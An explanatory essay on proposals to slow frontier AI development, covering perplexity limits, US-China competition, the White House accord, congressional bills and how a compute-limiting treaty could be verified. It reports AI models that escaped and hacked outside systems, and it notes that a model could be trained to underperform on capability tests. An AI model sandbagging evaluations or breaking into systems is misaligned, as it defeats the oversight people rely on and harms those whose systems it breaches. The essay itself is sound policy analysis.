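A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number and doesn't require anyone to write exams hard enough for a superintelligence.

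Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. A model could therefore stay within the limit while becoming more dangerous. The objection is convincing if perplexity is the only measure. Using several tests that are harder to game would help, though companies would then argue about which tests to include.

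A limit on capability also affects a lead differently from a limit on speed. Companies that all work at half speed stay in the same order, but if they all have to stop at a fixed level, the others catch up with the leader. A Chinese developer that was six months behind and ignored the limit would reach that level about six months after the American leader, so the American companies would have about that long to show that their safeguards were good enough to go on.

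### "A gift to China"

Trump has repeatedly answered calls for a slowdown by saying the United States must stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump's instinct is right. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, so his dispute with the administration is mainly over whether the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

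The objection that the United States would lose its lead is weak against safety rules that delay development by days. It is stronger against limits on the pace of development, because a mistake of a few months could use up the lead and a government may find it hard to lift restrictions in time. Congress can take years to repeal a law, and an agency that permits faster development will get the blame if something goes wrong. A law limiting the pace would therefore be safer if it included a clear rule for relaxing the limits, such as an automatic review if independent tests show that Chinese models are within two or three months of American ones.

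According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten the chip controls, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Beijing did not welcome his September essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China could still gain if the United States adopted the slowdown without the controls, so someone who shares Leavy's worry has good reason to insist on passing the controls first.

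### Who gains from slowing down

Some critics worry more about who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who attributes Amodei's proposals on China to commercial interests.

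The leading company could profit from a slowdown. If every developer improves at half speed, the company with the best model can sell it for twice as long before a rival matches it, and needs to spend less on a replacement. Rules with a fixed cost also favour large companies, since $25 million of testing is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

Whether a proposal protects the leading AI companies from competitors depends on its design. SB 53 and RAISE protect start-ups by targeting the largest developers. A waiting period first restricts the company with the most capable model, and a fixed limit on capability lets its rivals catch up. Slowing every company equally protects the leader most. Anthropic's support for the waiting period is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its general support for slowing down, although a voluntary 14-day wait is a small sacrifice.

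Amodei also argues that careful companies influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic instructs new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then often take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers the safety practices it sets as an example woefully inadequate.

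Embedded evaluators and enforceable laws would address much of Karpf's objection, because companies would no longer judge their own compliance. Amodei asks for both. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the regulations. A company that only wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite.

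### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Trump repealed many of President Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office in 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order on the review of frontier models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled (O'Brien, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

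1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

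The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open putting the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

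The accord can't cost the United States much of its lead, because it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. How much safety it adds will depend heavily on the auditors, and a company can choose a lenient one. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a professional auditor asks for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee might have heard such warnings, but the accord would not have required it to act on them.

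Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
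| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm from a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would delay sales, but it needn't slow research if the company can keep using the model internally. It might also preserve the U.S. lead by giving Chinese developers less time to copy the model. If internal use continues, though, the requirement would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside a company. The growth limits in the proposed SAFE AI Act could slow one, but they would noticeably shrink the U.S. lead if China didn't slow down too. Most of the act's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in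 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to have automated AI research before then.

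## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

Slowing down alone uses up a country's lead, so many supporters of a slower pace hope for an agreement between the United States and China that would let both take more time without either falling behind. The agreement would have to set a limit, let each side check that the other was keeping to it, and ensure that each had more to lose than to gain by cheating.

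### The limit and the temptation to break it

The choice of limit determines what inspectors have to look for.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors check | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in one training run | How many chips a country has and whether they are training models | Hidden chips, better algorithms |
| Share of chips used for AI research | What every large data centre is doing | Passing off research as ordinary use |
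| Ability of the best models | Test results | Hiding the best model, or training it to do badly on the tests |

A limit on what AI models can do would most directly address people's worries, but it is the hardest kind of limit to check because a finished model is only a file. Detailed proposals tend to start with chips and data centers, which are easier to check because they are physical objects.

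No inspection system will catch everything. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, loses L if others catch it, and has a chance d of getting caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay when

dL > (1 − d)G, or d > G / (G + L).

If the gain from a secret lead (G) equals the loss from the penalty for cheating (L), any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If G is nine times L, the chance has to be above 90%. People who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world put G very high, so they distrust any treaty that isn't nearly perfect. People who think a rushed secret project would probably lose control of its own AI put G much lower, which is why some of them see the race as a trust dilemma. Either way, other countries have to discover the cheating before the superintelligence is finished, since sanctions would do little to a country that already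 controlled one.

### A worked example

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

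The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training a model with more than 10^24 calculations in total. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using today's models, but nobody could train a new one with more than about a quarter of R1's computing power. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Raising the threshold every year would slow development instead of halting it, and inspectors could check compliance in the same way.

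The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council and get other countries to join by offering them security and access to AI, or by imposing sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

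Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might learn secrets. Governments might abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably reject the treaty.

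### What inspectors can count

Verification under the draft would work roughly like this:

1. **Find the existing chips.** Intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. **Track new chips.** This is easier, because only a few companies can make them.
3. **Bring the chips into monitored sites.** Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
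4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors on site determine whether they are training new models or running old ones.
5. **Check the permitted training.** Developers may use only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense if we work out what they can do. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. To reach the banned level, 16 chips would need

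10^24 / (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. They would pass the lower threshold in 18 days, so small groups could get away with some unapproved training.

A government could hide a much bigger site. The next table shows what a secret six-month training run would need, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment.

| Calculations in the run | H100 chips | Power |
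|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

Satellites can see the dedicated high-voltage lines and large cooling plant that a 220-megawatt data centre needs, but a 2-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary factory. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train Kimi K2 Thinking implies that fewer than 700 H100s, drawing about 1 megawatt, could have trained it in six months. Inspectors therefore couldn't rule out a secret model as good as the best Chinese models of 2025. They would have a much better chance of catching a project that tried to go well beyond today's frontier, because it would need many more chips for experiments and the final training run.

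The count also has to be very accurate. Suppose a country owns two million of these chips and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 20,000 could carry out 10^26 calculations in about five months, more than Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5. The danger depends on the number of missing chips rather than their share of the total, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on tracking down old chips as well as new ones.

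Smuggling has made it harder to account for chips. The servers that American prosecutors accuse one group of diverting to China were worth about as much as 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Smuggled chips are the least likely to have honest sales records, and their owners would have to admit to buying them illegally, so an agreement would probably need to include an amnesty.

### What is hard to see

Satellites cannot detect improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider both wrong and impractical. Progress can also come in jumps. The invention of the transformer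 alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and spy on each other. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. The ban is the weakest part of the plan, since one person can think of a better algorithm at home and test it on a few chips. It also gets harder to enforce as AI takes over more of the research, because a laboratory with fewer researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers.

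Inspectors may also struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. Ordinary use may also be dangerous if the model is doing AI research. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before such AI existed, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspections.

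Since November 2025, AI has begun to speed up research at companies such as Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably have to stop large data centres from running automated AI research. An inspector could easily mistake this research for a software company's normal coding.

### How to inspect without giving away secrets

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Under the New START treaty, Americans and Russians could count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. From 1996 to 2002, the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would measure the radiation from a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the container held more than an agreed amount of plutonium.

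Inspectors might be able to check a slowdown by monitoring chips. Training a large model needs fast links among thousands of chips, whereas a company can serve customers using many small groups of chips. A sealed meter could record how much data moves between the groups, but not its contents. The owner could also keep an encrypted log of the chips' work. Inspectors would pick a few parts of the log at random and have a trusted computer repeat those calculations in the owner's building, so the model would never leave it. They would see only whether the results matched.

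These tools are much less mature than the nuclear ones. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks are at an early stage and that a chip's owner could probably defeat them if nobody knew where the chip was. Their plan therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access, which again risks exposing secrets. American companies have more to lose, because a spy on an inspection team could steal the weights of their best model and immediately erase the American lead. China has reason to worry that a list of its data centres would also serve as a list of targets, and some Americans have already proposed preparing to attack them.

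### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Distrust alone doesn't make an agreement between the United States and China impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each expected the other to cheat if it could. Under the first major one, in 1972, they counted missile silos and submarines by satellite and had no inspectors on the ground. Chip factories, like uranium enrichment plants, are also few, expensive and hard to build secretly.

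A few hidden warheads wouldn't have mattered much under New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Another 50 wouldn't have made a first strike safe. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, though, a single hidden project could matter enormously. An AI treaty may therefore need better detection than a nuclear one, even though AI chips are harder to count than missiles, because private companies own most of them and use them for many purposes, from advertising to medicine.

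The ban on biological weapons, which a country can develop in ordinary-looking laboratories, is a closer and more discouraging parallel to the ban on research. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments didn't grasp its size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case shows how large a secret research programme can get, but it isn't evidence that a verified ban would fail, because the treaty had no inspections.

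The superpowers also reached their first agreements when they were roughly equal. China has refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It also has far fewer AI chips than the United States, so it could object to a freeze on AI for the same reason. Negotiating also takes time. The 1972 agreement took two and a half years, and at METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI can handle would double about eight times in that period.

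An AI agreement is easier than a nuclear arms agreement in one respect, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, might start pursuing its own goals. A government that believes this has some reason to restrain its own developers whatever its rival does, so it has less to gain from cheating.

### The state visit and the Shenzhen meeting

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the summit, the leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI, a communication channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).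 Some people compare the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but nobody has said which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The official texts from September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, but the accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ much more.

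| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence (SI)" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| September: next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: the risks of AI | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | The countries should coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control |
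| November: cooperation | Military safeguards, while competition goes on | Trump wants more cooperation on "super intelligence" |

The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This matters because an agreement to limit superintelligence would have to define the term.

Trump quickly ruled out going further. On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, he said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing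 AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He signed the White House accord with American company leaders the same day. These statements are consistent with the incident channel because it doesn't limit anyone's AI.

Bessent announced on 10 November that the dialogue would go ahead. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls and extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence but not its definition. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI,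 according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent gave the most specific account, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes neither this pledge nor the guardrails. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, so Bessent may well be right, but until China confirms the pledge, it is much less solid than the September channel. The pledge would also be a modest step beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

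Neither meeting produced a limit on AI development or a plan for inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Talks with the chip controls in place

Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it badly. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its chip controls, which would also give it something to trade.

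Chinese commentators see this as containment, or as a way to serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Even without those suspicions, China has reason to dislike the terms. If both countries stopped training better models while the controls stayed in place, the deal would lock in an American advantage of about five to one in computing power. The United States also tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which probably made the offer look worse.

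The United States could let China buy more chips if China kept them in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar, offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join their proposed agreement. The United States might be safer if China had a million monitored chips than if it had 100,000 smuggled ones. But if the monitoring failed, the United States would have given China what it lacked most, which is computing power.

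Sceptics say that China would cheat, or would sign only because it was behind. The second objection applies to almost any country, and Trump's remark about not opening up while leading reflects the same reasoning from the leader's position. It isn't a good reason to refuse a deal, because a country that signs out of self-interest can still be a reliable partner if it would lose more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. The danger of cheating is more serious, and it is the main reason Aschenbrenner called an early treaty "fanciful".

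Supporters answer that the two countries don't need to trust each other, because both fear losing control of AI. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen fit this claim, as does the warning about human survival that the Party's journal *Qiushi* published three days earlier. In the United States, Beall (2025) told Congress that superintelligence built by any nation in today's conditions could mean "an existential crisis". In a September poll that KSL cites, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

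The leaders who would have to sign an agreement are less worried. Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax", and Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down even while warning about AI's dangers. A serious accident could change this quickly, but after OpenAI's escaped models broke into another company's systems in July, the two governments had by autumn agreed only to set up a channel for reporting such incidents.

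### What verification research could settle

Some of these disagreements are about testable facts. A government could test whether inspectors would discover a secret data centre by having one team hide a few thousand chips in its own country and another team look for them. A company could test whether meters can distinguish training from ordinary use by running an undisclosed mixture of both and letting inspectors guess which is which. Hackers could attack the seals and monitoring devices. Researchers could track how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, which would show how long a limit based on chips would remain useful. The United States and China could each do most of this at home without showing the other anything.

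If the results showed that search teams missed a 700-chip site nine times out of ten, supporters of a treaty would have to admit that it couldn't stop a country from secretly training a fairly strong model. If the teams found nine out of ten sites with 20,000 chips, sceptics would have to argue that a secret lead was worth more than nine times the penalty for getting caught, not just that China would like to cheat.

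Tests can't show how much either government values winning, or how it would respond to a violation. Inspectors would rarely have conclusive proof of one. If they reported an 80% chance that a building contained an illegal cluster rather than, say, a factory, a president would have to decide whether to impose sanctions, sabotage the site or restart American development.
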